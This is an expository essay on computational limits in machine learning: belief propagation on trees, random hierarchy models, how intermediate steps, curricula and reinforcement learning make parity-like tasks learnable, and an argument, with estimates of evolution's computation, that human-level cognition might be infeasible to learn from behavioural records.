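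All these constructions rely on parities, which are very sensitive to errors. Sharan and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that sequences might be much easier to predict if good predictions remain possible after some symbols have been corrupted.

### Labels passed down a tree

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree whose phrases divide into smaller phrases and finally into words. Broadcasting on trees, the earlier example in which belief propagation succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail, is a mathematical model of such a hierarchy. Every node has d children, each child's random label depends on its parent's, and the task is to infer the root's label from the leaves' labels, ℓ levels down.

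The simplest method is to count how many leaves have each label. Suppose there are two labels, and each child copies its parent with probability λ and otherwise gets a random label. Each of the d^ℓ leaves then has correlation λ^ℓ with the root, so the root's label shifts the count by about (dλ)^ℓ. The count fluctuates by at least about d^(ℓ/2), so the ratio of signal to noise is at most about

(dλ²)^(ℓ/2).

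This vanishes in deep trees if dλ² is below 1, and counting works if dλ² is above 1. The value dλ² = 1 is the Kesten–Stigum threshold for trees. With three children per node, counting works if λ is above about 0.58. For other ways of passing on labels, λ is the size of the transition matrix's second-largest eigenvalue.

With two labels that are treated alike, no method works below the threshold. With more labels, the root can still be recoverable there. Consider three labels with these rules:

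- The children of A are A or B, with probability 1/2 each.
- The children of B are C with probability 2/3, and A or B with probability 1/6 each.
- The children of C are A, B or C, with probability 1/3 each.

Each of a node's grandchildren is equally likely to be A, B or C, whatever the node's own label. A single leaf two or more levels below the root therefore carries no information about the root's label, and λ is zero. But if every node has 100 children, the share of them labeled C is about 0 when the parent is A, 2/3 when it is B and 1/3 when it is C. That share is enough to identify the parent's label more than 99.9% of the time. Repeating this step level by level recovers the root's label just as reliably, however deep the tree is.

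Koehler and Mossel (2021), in *Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials*, proved that low-degree polynomials, even those whose degree is a small power of the number of leaves N, have no correlation with the root in models of this type. Information survives only if a method combines siblings at every level, so the number of leaves it has to consider together doubles with each level. Combining siblings level by level still works when noise replaces a small constant share of the leaves, so this failure of low-degree polynomials differs from the one with Gaussian elimination.

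Huang and Mossel (2025), in *Optimal Low degree hardness for Broadcasting on Trees*, extended this to essentially every way of passing on labels below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. But belief propagation calculates the probability of each label at each node, from the leaves upwards, in time proportional to N. There is therefore no gap here, although the usual reading of low-degree results would predict one.

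Belief propagation works like a neural network with one layer per level of the tree. Huang and Mossel note that a network with far fewer layers must fail if its units compute polynomials of fixed degree, because the whole network is then a low-degree polynomial. The learning method matters too. Koehler and Mossel showed that a standard form of kernel regression, which fits a smooth function to labeled examples, needs a number of examples exponential in a power of N.

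### Learning the rules of a hierarchy

Belief propagation requires knowing the rules by which labels pass down the tree. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) studied whether networks can learn such rules from examples. In its random hierarchy model, each class label can expand into any of m groups of s symbols, each of those symbols can expand into any of m groups of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The rules are random, except that no group can come from two symbols. The network receives only the bottom level and has to predict the class.

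With eight classes, eight symbols per level, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 4, each input has 16 symbols and there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs. In the experiments, networks with more layers than the hierarchy needed about

(number of classes) · m^L

examples, or about 33,000 in this case. Since the input length is s^L, this is polynomial in the length. Networks with only two layers needed a fixed share of all possible inputs.

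The deep networks succeeded by finding synonyms, which are different groups of symbols that come from the same higher-level symbol. Synonyms have the same correlation with the class. With enough examples to measure these correlations, a network can treat synonyms as one symbol, which shortens the input by a factor of s. Each additional level weakens the correlations, so the number of examples needed grows by a factor of m.

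*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent can learn such hierarchies from about m^L examples. The proof uses a network whose layers match the tree, trained one layer at a time. It also requires the class to be correlated with parts of the input at the lowest level.

A hierarchy alone does not guarantee that deep networks can learn a task easily. Suppose that 0 expands into 00 or 11, and 1 into 01 or 10. After four levels, the class is the parity of 16 bits. These rules fit the random hierarchy model with m = 2, and its formula would predict that about 32 examples are enough. But no pair of neighbouring bits is correlated with the class, so a network cannot begin by grouping synonyms. Random rules over a large vocabulary almost never have this property. The model therefore explains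 why typical hierarchies are easy for deep networks to learn, but designed rules could behave like parities.

A network learns rules in a different order when it predicts a missing symbol instead of a class. According to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026), the hardest step is the one that depends on the longest path between a group of symbols and the target. The lowest rules are therefore the hardest to learn from a class label, which is at the top of the tree. A missing symbol is at the bottom, near others from the same small branch, so a network can learn the low-level rules first. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) lists this bottom-up order among the predictions of the random hierarchy model.

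The number of permitted rules also affects how fast transformers learn. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) describes transformers trained on four-symbol sequences from random two-level grammars. When the grammar was dense, with many possible expansions for each symbol, the transformers learned one level at a time. Even with a single level, training time grew in proportion to the vocabulary for dense grammars, but only as its square root for sparse ones. A vocabulary 100 times larger therefore takes 100 times as long to learn with a dense grammar and 10 times as long with a sparse one.

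### What a low average error can hide

In the automaton with 1,000 random bits and a noisy parity, an ideal predictor needs about 1,000.5 bits to encode each string. A predictor that has learned nothing and treats every symbol as a coin toss needs 1,001, so its average error is within 0.05% of the best possible. Sharan and colleagues had to put many parities into their construction because failing on a single one would hardly have changed the average error.

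The same can happen in text if a few symbols depend on long computations, such as the last line of a difficult calculation. Most of the average error comes from common words and local grammar. Sharan and colleagues therefore saw their positive result partly as a warning about using average error to measure progress. They suggested scoring predictors only at chosen positions, as a question-answering test does, or giving more weight to less common symbols.

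Small errors can also add up when a model generates text. In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the leaves of broadcast trees, read from left to right. One of their languages had two symbols, three children per node and eight levels, so each sequence had 6,561 symbols. Given the position in the tree, the past and future symbols share at most 8 bits of information, one for each label on the path down from the root. By the short-memory bound, a predictor that uses 64 symbols can therefore achieve an average error of 0.125 bits or less.

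But sequences generated with such short contexts were clearly wrong as a whole. In the true language, a sequence is often strongly skewed towards one symbol, because the root influences every leaf. The generated sequences were much less skewed. The theory predicts that each level of the tree outside the context divides the variance of the total by about 2.43, so four missing levels divide it by about 35.

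In another of their languages, the symbols were three colours and no child could have its parent's colour. Transformers with short contexts almost never produced a sequence that any valid tree could explain, even though each small part was consistent. A small working memory was the remedy in both languages. For the two-symbol language, the position and the labels on the path take about 21 bits, which is enough to generate sequences with exactly the right probabilities. Transformers that wrote down such a memory as they went produced nearly correct sequences with a context of 64 symbols. However, Gaitonde and colleagues had inserted the correct memory contents into the training data, and ordinary text does not include its hidden labels. Here too, the difficulty was too little information in the context, not too little computing time.

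*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) is one of two theoretical results from that year on what next-symbol training can achieve in principle. It concerns recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a fixed-size memory. If training minimises the average loss, no test of limited size can distinguish the network's output from the real data over a window of many symbols. In the parity example, a simple test that uses the hidden subset could distinguish coin tosses from the real strings, so a network that meets the theorem's guarantee must have learned the parity. The theorem assumes that training finds the minimum, and nobody knows how to do that quickly for noisy parity.

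*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers the more realistic case in which no available model fits the data exactly. The learned model's error over whole sequences can then exceed that of the best available model by a factor that grows with the sequence length H. A learner with unlimited computation can keep this factor constant. But under a strong version of the noisy-parity assumption, no polynomial-time learner can always keep it below e^((log H)^(1−c)), for any fixed c > 0, even for a simple family of linear predictors. This bound grows faster than any power of log H but more slowly than any power of H.

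*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) summarises work by Jiang and colleagues, who divide the information in a dataset into structure that a learner with limited computation can absorb and a remainder that looks random to it. A sequence made by a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no absorbable structure, even though a short program produces all of it. Jiang and colleagues found far more absorbable structure in text than in images for a similar amount of computation. Their measurements cannot show how much of the remainder in text is structure that a learner with more time could find.

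## What closes a gap

In sparse PCA, enough extra samples close the gap. Extra data can replace computation in more ordinary learning problems too, as Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz showed in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013).

Suppose a search engine has to predict from a three-word query whether the user will click on an advertisement. A weighted vote gives each of n possible words a weight and predicts a click if the weights of the query's three words sum to more than a threshold. If one such vote fitted the data perfectly, a fast algorithm could find it and there would be no gap. The problem is hard in the realistic case, where every vote makes some wrong predictions and the learner's error rate has to come within ε of the best vote's.

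With unlimited time, a learner can compare all the votes and needs about n/ε² examples. A simpler learner can store the most common outcome for every possible query. This takes little computation but about n³/ε² examples, because there are about n³ queries. Daniely and colleagues found a fast method that needs only about n²/ε². It sorts the examples by their first word, which leaves a separate two-word problem for each first word. Two-word problems have no significant gap, so a fast algorithm can solve each from about n/ε² examples. These counts leave out constants and logarithms.

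| Learner | Examples, times 1/ε² | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited search | n | 10,000 |
| Fast learner, conjectured | n^1.5 | 1,000,000 |
| Fast learner, known | n² | 100,000,000 |
| Table of all queries | n³ | 10¹² |

The evidence that fast learners need more than n/ε² examples comes from random logical formulas with three variables per clause. Uriel Feige conjectured that when the number of clauses is proportional to n, no fast algorithm can certify that such a formula is far from having a solution. Daniely and colleagues turned each clause into an example. If the formula has a solution or nearly has one, some weighted vote gets about three-quarters of the examples right. If the formula is random, each label is random too, with even odds. A fast learner that needed only n/ε² examples could train on 1% of the examples and predict the rest. An error rate near one half would show that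 the formula was random, and a rate near a quarter would show that it was not. This fast test would refute Feige's conjecture.

This argument fails if the learner needs to see most of the clauses, because the learner could then memorise random labels. A stronger version of the conjecture rules out fast learning from n^1.499 examples, but not from n^1.5, where fast algorithms for certifying random formulas begin to work.

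### A few known members of a clique

The planted clique problem provides a single graph and no way to collect more data, but a few correct hints can make it easy. Suppose someone names ten members of a hidden clique of 100 in a graph of a million vertices. The other 90 members are all connected to these ten, while a vertex outside the clique is connected to all ten with probability 1/1,024. The common neighbours of the ten are therefore the other 90 members and about 977 outsiders.

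In this smaller graph, a clique member has about 578 edges on average and an outsider about 533, with a standard deviation of about 16 for both. The 90 vertices with the most edges therefore include about 70 members. Keeping every vertex with edges to at least three-quarters of these 90, as Alon and colleagues do, then recovers the clique. If one of the ten names is wrong, repeating the procedure with each name left out in turn takes only ten attempts.

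| Known members | Outsiders among their common neighbours | Members left to find | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 | 98 | 1 in 10⁸ |
| 5 | 31,000 | 95 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 977 | 90 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| 20 | 1 | 80 | 1 in 10⁸¹ |

Anyone with enough time could work out the ten names from the graph, so the hint saves computation without adding information. The algorithms that Kunisky and Mao improved find slightly smaller cliques by guessing such seeds, but guessing all ten correctly at random would take about 10⁴⁰ tries.

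### Showing the intermediate steps

For parity, the most useful hint is a running total. In the earlier problem with 1,000 input bits, six of them relevant, each example would show the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on up to all six. The first total depends on one of 499,500 possible pairs. Once the learner knows that pair, the next total adds one of the 998 other bits, and so on. The learner has only 503,486 candidates to check instead of 1.4 × 10¹⁵, and 30 examples eliminate all the wrong ones with better than 99.9% probability. With 20 relevant bits, the number of candidates grows only to about 517,000, compared with 3 × 10⁴¹ without the totals.

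Gradient descent benefits for the same reason. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that a simple recurrent network can learn the parity of an unknown half of d input bits in polynomially many steps if it is also trained on the parities of pairs of the relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on. Without these intermediate labels, gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs needs exponentially many steps. They also trained a transformer the size of the language model BERT-base on the 32-bit task. It learned nothing from final answers alone in more than two million steps, but learned the task easily with the intermediate labels.

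During training, the network receives the correct earlier totals at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. After training, it has to use its own totals, so one mistake can make all the later ones wrong. Still, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.001% per step, that chance is at most 1%.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer designed to multiply pairs can learn every step of a parity computation in a single gradient update. If bits take the values +1 and −1, the parity of two bits is their product. Multiplying a step's label by the two values it depends on always gives +1, while the product with any other pair averages zero. With 1,000 bits and 10,000 examples, the sample averages for wrong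 pairs rarely exceed 0.06. The gradient is therefore much larger for the weights that connect a step to its two correct inputs.

Learning is harder if the transformer has to build on its own totals during training, because early mistakes obscure the signal for later steps. In experiments with 64 bits, 32 of them relevant, the model improved on the intermediate steps, but its final answers remained no better than chance. The problem was solved by blocking each level of intermediate steps until the level below it produced informative outputs. The theoretical version of this method learns one level per update, so it needs five updates for 32 relevant bits.

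The result of Wies and colleagues extends to every rule that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute. Such a rule can be computed by a circuit of simple gates, each with a few inputs, and a network can learn all the gates if the examples show every gate's output. This includes rules that cryptographers designed to be unlearnable from inputs and outputs alone. Attackers similarly exploit intermediate values of a cipher when a device's power consumption reveals them.

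Written steps can also reduce how much data a learner with unlimited time needs. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied a fixed rule that produces one symbol at a time for T steps, ending with the answer. If examples show only the answer, the number needed can grow in proportion to T, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the class of possible rules. If examples show every step, the number needed does not depend on T, provided the class has finite VC dimension. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much better guarantee with written steps than without for transformers that learn the parity of all their input bits.

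### When only the final answer counts

Many language models learn to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out an attempt and training makes successful attempts more likely. A reward for each correct step works much like intermediate labels. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) shows that such a reward lets a transformer learn all the steps of a sparse parity in one update. A reward for only the final answer gives much less guidance. If a solution has 20 steps and the model has to guess between two options at each one, only about one attempt in a million gets every step right.

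Rare worked examples can make up for this. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to predict sequences containing 50 bits and their parity. A quarter of the sequences also included all the running totals. After more than ten million sequences, the models could produce correct running totals, but when they always chose the most likely next symbol, they skipped the totals and guessed the parity. Brief reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy from 50% to 100%.

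The reason for the guessing is a simple calculation. Suppose a share p of the training sequences includes the totals. A model that has learned those sequences writes out the totals with probability p and otherwise guesses the answer at once. The first running total is just the first bit, and a guess also equals the first bit half the time. Once the model has written that bit, the probability that it continues with the totals is

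p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p),

which exceeds one half only if p is above 1/3. Reinforcement learning raises p because long attempts are always right and short ones only half the time. If the model trains only on its own correct attempts, the odds of a long attempt double in every round. Starting from p = 1%, six rounds are enough to pass 1/3, and starting from one in a million takes 19.

But the model must first learn to produce the totals. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the whole process takes polynomial time as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare. When they trained models on seven-digit multiplication, with worked solutions in 10% of the examples, the models did not learn the procedure, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen it.

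Easy problems can help even without worked solutions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two long chains of points. Given a starting point, the model must find the end of the same chain by writing down one point after another, and the reward depends only on which end it reaches. Initially, the model moves forward slightly more often than backward and sometimes jumps to the other chain. If it starts far from the end, it almost always jumps before it finishes, so it reaches either end about equally often, and a small improvement in its steps barely changes its success rate. The same improvement noticeably raises its success rate if it starts close to the end.

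A simple transformer provably needs exponential time to learn if every training problem starts far from the end of its chain. If a fixed share of problems start within a fixed distance of the end, learning takes polynomial time, and the model can then follow chains from any starting point. A similar effect appeared when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, was trained on systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6%, but training only on very easy problems was not enough.

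If worked solutions exist, a teacher can create easy problems by revealing most of a solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes such a method for a chain of parities. At first the model has to supply only the final step, and the hint gets shorter as the model improves. The model never has to find more than one unfamiliar step at a time, and each step has only two options, so successful attempts remain common.

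### Choosing and ordering the inputs

A learner that can choose its own inputs does not need to see any intermediate steps. In the parity problem with six relevant bits, it can set some of the 1,000 bits to one and the rest to zero. The answer shows whether the bits set to one include an odd number of relevant ones. If they do, and the learner splits them in half, exactly one half contains an odd number, and one more question shows which. About ten questions narrow the search to a single relevant bit. The learner can then allow for that bit's effect and look for the next. Finding all six takes about 65 questions, close to the minimum of 51, and almost no computation.

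Choosing inputs also helps when 10% of the answers are wrong. No fast method is known for this case when the inputs are random and the number of relevant bits grows with n. A learner that chooses its inputs can ask about a random input and then about the same input with one bit changed. The two answers should differ if that bit is relevant and agree if it is not. If errors are independent, this comparison is correct 82% of the time. Fifty comparisons per bit identify all the relevant bits with better than 99% probability.

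Uneven inputs give some of the same benefit to a learner that cannot ask questions. Suppose each of the 1,000 bits is one only 1% of the time. The parity is then odd about 95% of the time when a relevant bit is one, because the other five are usually all zero, but only about 6% of the time when an irrelevant bit is one. With 3,000 examples, the learner can find all six relevant bits by counting how often the parity is odd when each bit is one. This would not work with balanced inputs, where the parity is odd half the time whichever bit is one.

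Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied data in which a small share of the inputs is uneven in this way and the rest are balanced. If training mixes them, the uneven inputs contribute little to each average gradient, and noise can hide their effect. Training on the uneven inputs first lets the network find the relevant bits, and it can then learn from all the data. When uneven inputs are rare enough, a network with d input bits learns in about d steps with this ordering, while networks of similar size need at least about d² steps without it, assuming noisy gradients. The uneven inputs can be selected by counting their ones, without knowing the rule in advance.

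Ordering did not always help in their experiments. With 100 bits, five of them relevant, it greatly reduced training time when uneven inputs were rare, but was slightly harmful when they made up half the data. When the rule was the sum of a parity of five bits and a parity of six other bits, ordering sped up learning of the five-bit part but not of the whole rule. It hardly helped with a rule that combined a two-bit parity and a six-bit parity.

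### Where hints come from and when they fail

If a solution is easy to check, a learner can replace a hint of b bits by trying all 2^b possibilities, so a hint of a few times log n bits saves only a polynomial amount of time. A hint that makes an infeasible problem feasible must be longer, and its source must have done the corresponding work or known the answer from the start. Someone who writes out the running totals of a hidden parity must already know which bits are relevant. Someone who names ten members of the clique of 100, a hint of about 133 bits, must have planted the clique or found it.

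Intermediate steps also have to be close together. Wies and colleagues left open whether a constant number of steps could give an advantage like the one they proved. For a plain search over hidden parities, the number of steps has to grow with the number of relevant bits, because the search still has to find all the bits between one total and the next together. The table is for 20 relevant bits out of 1,000.

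| Totals shown before the final answer | Relevant bits between totals | Sets to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 1 | 10 | 5 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 5 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 9 | 2 | 5 × 10⁶ |

The amount of information in a hint does not determine how much it helps. Suppose a graph contains a hidden clique of 100 vertices. One hint could name ten of its members. Another, which Brennan and Bresler use for reductions, divides the graph's vertices into 100 groups that each contain one member. The grouping rules out slightly more possible cliques than the ten names do, but it helps known fast algorithms little because it does not identify any member whose neighbours could reveal the rest.

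A problem can stay hard even when part of the answer is known. Known clique members help to find the others because every member has an edge to every other, but the relevant bits of a parity have no such connection. Suppose 20 bits out of 1,000 are relevant, some labels are wrong, and the learner is told five of the relevant bits. It still has to find the other 15 together, among about 6 × 10³² possible sets.

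Asking questions doesn't close every gap either. It makes parity easy to learn because changing one bit of the input shows whether that bit matters. But a pseudorandom function is defined so that each answer looks like a new coin toss to any fast learner, even one that chooses all the inputs and bases each on the earlier answers. Such a learner needs some other kind of help, such as part of the secret seed or a view of the intermediate calculations.

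## The argument that human-level cognition lies in a gap

A pseudorandom function has a short program, and a few examples determine it, yet no feasible learner can find it. Human-level cognition might have the same combination of properties. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Some program, fast enough to run in practice, produces human-level behaviour.
2. The available records of human behaviour contain enough information to single out this program or an equivalent one.
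3. Every feasible learner that starts from these records fails to find any such program.

If all three are true, human-level cognition lies in a hard regime. An unlimited search through programs would find it using existing data, but no practical amount of training would. The argument does not imply that machines cannot think, since it assumes that a suitable program exists.

If the brain is a physical system that a computer can simulate, then a program with human-level cognition exists. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote figures of about a thousand operations per second to simulate a neuron very simply and about a million to simulate it realistically. Simulating a brain of 10¹¹ neurons would then take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, which large computers can perform. People who think that thought is not a computational process will reject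 the premise, and then the question of a gap does not arise.

### Related arguments

Few people have discussed this argument directly. The closest discussion is *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post by a user called Squark, who argues that finding a program for artificial general intelligence (AGI) may well be intractable, and that evolution found one only through extraordinary luck. But Squark considered designing such a program by any means, and did not ask whether records of behaviour would be enough to determine it.

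*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they are based on. One category covers skills that a computer could perform but that a language model could not learn from a feasible amount of data. The taxonomy has no separate category for arguments that there is enough data but not enough computation.

Another related argument concerns explanation. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a result by Patricia Rich and three colleagues that inferring which cognitive process produced observed behaviour is intractable, even for scientists whose observations are complete and error-free.

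*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that creating human-like cognition is provably intractable. In its formal problem, a learner can sample situations paired with human responses and use any method to produce a program of limited size that predicts the responses slightly better than guessing. The proof that this is NP-hard starts from the known hard problem of telling whether some short program predicts a set of labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the proof allows any distribution of situations and responses. Human behaviour has one particular, highly structured distribution, and a learner could succeed on it while failing on contrived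 ones. If "image recognition" replaced "human-like cognition", the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify photographs, which they have done well since 2012. The theorem therefore shows only that some functions are unlearnable, which Valiant had established in 1984. Guerzhoy's objection does not refute the gap argument, which concerns the actual distribution of human behaviour and does not claim to be a proof, but the theorem does not support that argument either.

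### How much information people inherit

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to specify, so the genome contains at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Whatever DNA contributes to people's ability to think has to fit within that limit. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2024, or roughly 2,400 tokens for every bit of the genome.

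The earlier counting argument for yes-or-no rules suggests that this is plenty of data, and a similar argument works for text. Suppose a learner with unlimited time considers every program that is L bits long. It starts by giving them all equal weight. After each token, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program had assigned to that token. Its own forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts. The best program starts with a share of 2^(−L) of the total weight, so the learner assigns the whole text at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the best program does. Over the whole text, its forecasts therefore cost at most

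L extra bits.

With L = 6.2 billion and 15 trillion tokens, the average loss is at most 0.0004 bits per token, so existing records could plausibly determine a program as short as the genome. In *What is Thought?*, Baum (2004) relies on a similar principle, that a compact program which fits enough examples should also work on new ones.

The comparison leaves out experience. The genome builds a brain rather than predicting text directly, and that brain then learns for twenty years from sights, sounds and other people. Most of this experience is not recorded in any text, and a program for an adult mind might have to include some of it. How much is unclear, but people born blind think at a human level, so most visual experience must be unnecessary.

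The genome is also a very compressed description of the brain. An adult brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and listing them would take more bits than the corpus has tokens. The bound therefore applies only if the learner searches through short descriptions and simulates how each one develops into a brain. An unlimited search could do this, but it would be very hard for any practical method.

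Finally, a learner can have a small average loss and still fail badly at an important skill. Suppose the skill affects one token in a million, or 15 million tokens in the corpus. Even if the learner loses 10 bits on each of these, the total is only 150 million bits, well within the allowance of 6.2 billion. The bound therefore does not guarantee that the learner acquires the skill. The records can single out a human-level program only if they contain enough cases in which lesser programs go wrong.

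A commenter on *On zero knowledge intelligence*, another forum post, sees the small size of DNA as a reason to think machines could learn much more efficiently than they do now. But the genome shows only that a short description exists, which the gap argument accepts. The argument's controversial claim is that nobody can feasibly find such a description from the records.

### Why every feasible learner might fail

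Some short programs appear to be infeasible to learn from examples, such as the standard cipher AES. Its program takes a few pages, and a phone can run it millions of times a second. With a 128-bit key, two known pairs of input and output blocks almost always determine the key. Yet even with a trillion pairs, no known feasible method can predict the output for a new block better than chance. No theorem excludes human cognition from the class of behaviours that are easy to produce but infeasible to learn. Such a theorem would have to show that anything evolution can build is learnable from its behaviour, and nobody knows how to prove that.

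Human behaviour includes some unlearnable functions, because people can encrypt messages by hand. Guerzhoy considers this case and finds it unnatural, since obviously no learner can predict encrypted text if the key is missing from its data. Lacking someone's secret key also doesn't make a system less intelligent. For the gap argument to hold, some part of thinking that everyone uses would have to be as hard to infer from behaviour as a cipher's key.

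Human-level cognition could lie in a gap even though people learn quickly, because they may inherit the part that is hard to find. According to Hsu's summary of Baum's theory (2009), DNA has programmed the mind to consider only meaningful possibilities. Baum has also argued that finding compact programs of this kind is NP-hard. If he is right, a child learns quickly because evolution has already done the computationally demanding part of the search. Palermo's review of Baum's book (2020) similarly describes the genome as a compression of the results of a far larger computation.

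### How large evolution's search was

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues that because evolution found algorithms for reasoning, there is an upper limit on how hard they can be to discover. One commenter replies that this limit is not very useful, because evolution had an enormous amount of computation available in physical systems.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the process. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons. This total is deliberately high, since bees and ants have more neurons than fruit flies, but most insects are smaller and may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied it by ten to allow for all other animals. Nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years, and to simulate 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years within a single year, a computer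 would have to run a billion times faster than real time. The table shows what this would require.

| How the simulation models a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | For one human brain | For repeating evolution in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1,200,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁰ |
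| Neurons with many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the overall range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although their figures for single neurons imply a lower end of about 10³⁴. The fastest computer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Engineers would not have to repeat evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on unrelated traits such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such inefficiencies would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range that includes both an easy search and a hopeless one. With very simple neurons, the whole process takes about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need 30 seconds if engineers saved 25 orders of magnitude, but about 10¹⁴ years if they saved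 only five.

Unlike a learner, evolution also had no examples of human behaviour to imitate and received only rough feedback from survival and reproduction. Examples could greatly reduce the computation the search needs, so the amount evolution used is not a minimum for learning. But examples need not help much, since ciphers are designed so that the key stays hard to find even with many examples of messages and their encryptions.

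Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if producing minds is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP. But both could be false, because intractability describes how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, while the human mind evolved once, with a finite amount of computation. A billion years of animal life could have performed a search of 10⁴⁴ operations, even if that is far more than any computer could perform.

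### How lucky evolution could have been

Luck could also have shortened the search. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, which then evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets. In both, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Because of this observation selection effect, we may not be able to tell from our existence alone how hard the search was.

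Whether our existence favours the easy scenario over the hard one depends on an unsettled question about probability. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of a suitable kind. If the suitable observers are evolved intelligent beings, they all live on planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence favours neither scenario. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes the easy scenario about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely than it otherwise would be, enough to overwhelm almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people may object to settling a biological question in this way.

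Even enormous luck could account for only a small part of the genome. A guess that succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tries supplies about 3,300 bits, the content of some 1,700 base pairs. Baum roughly estimated, in a figure Shulman and Bostrom quote, that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Even if 10⁴⁰ creatures had each tested a different sequence, they could have tried every possible sequence only up to a length of about 66 base pairs. Baum concluded that evolution could not have relied on brute force. Selection must have found most of the useful parts of the genome through partial improvements, though a small component could still have come from luck. Even a 128-bit component would be beyond the reach of any feasible search if only the complete component helped.

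Selection effects do not distort the evidence from other species in the same way. Observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, but they need not find that anything like it evolved elsewhere. Yet octopuses have memory, communicate visually and use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also developed advanced abilities on separate branches. Coombs and Trestman (2025) argue in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* that vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and arthropods independently evolved complex brains and cognition.

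So the path from primitive nervous systems to fairly clever animals was probably not extremely hard, though it could have depended on some rare feature of the common ancestor. The evidence also does not cover the step from clever animals to humans, which happened only once. Humans may have prevented a second case by occupying the niche first, so the single occurrence does not show that this step was hard.

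The timing of evolution limits the number of lucky steps. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within their habitable period T, the share that succeed by time t is therefore

(t / T)^n.

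Humans appeared after about 80% of the Earth's habitable period had passed. If there were seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would complete them at least this early, compared with about one in five billion if there were a hundred. Under the model, it is also very likely that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

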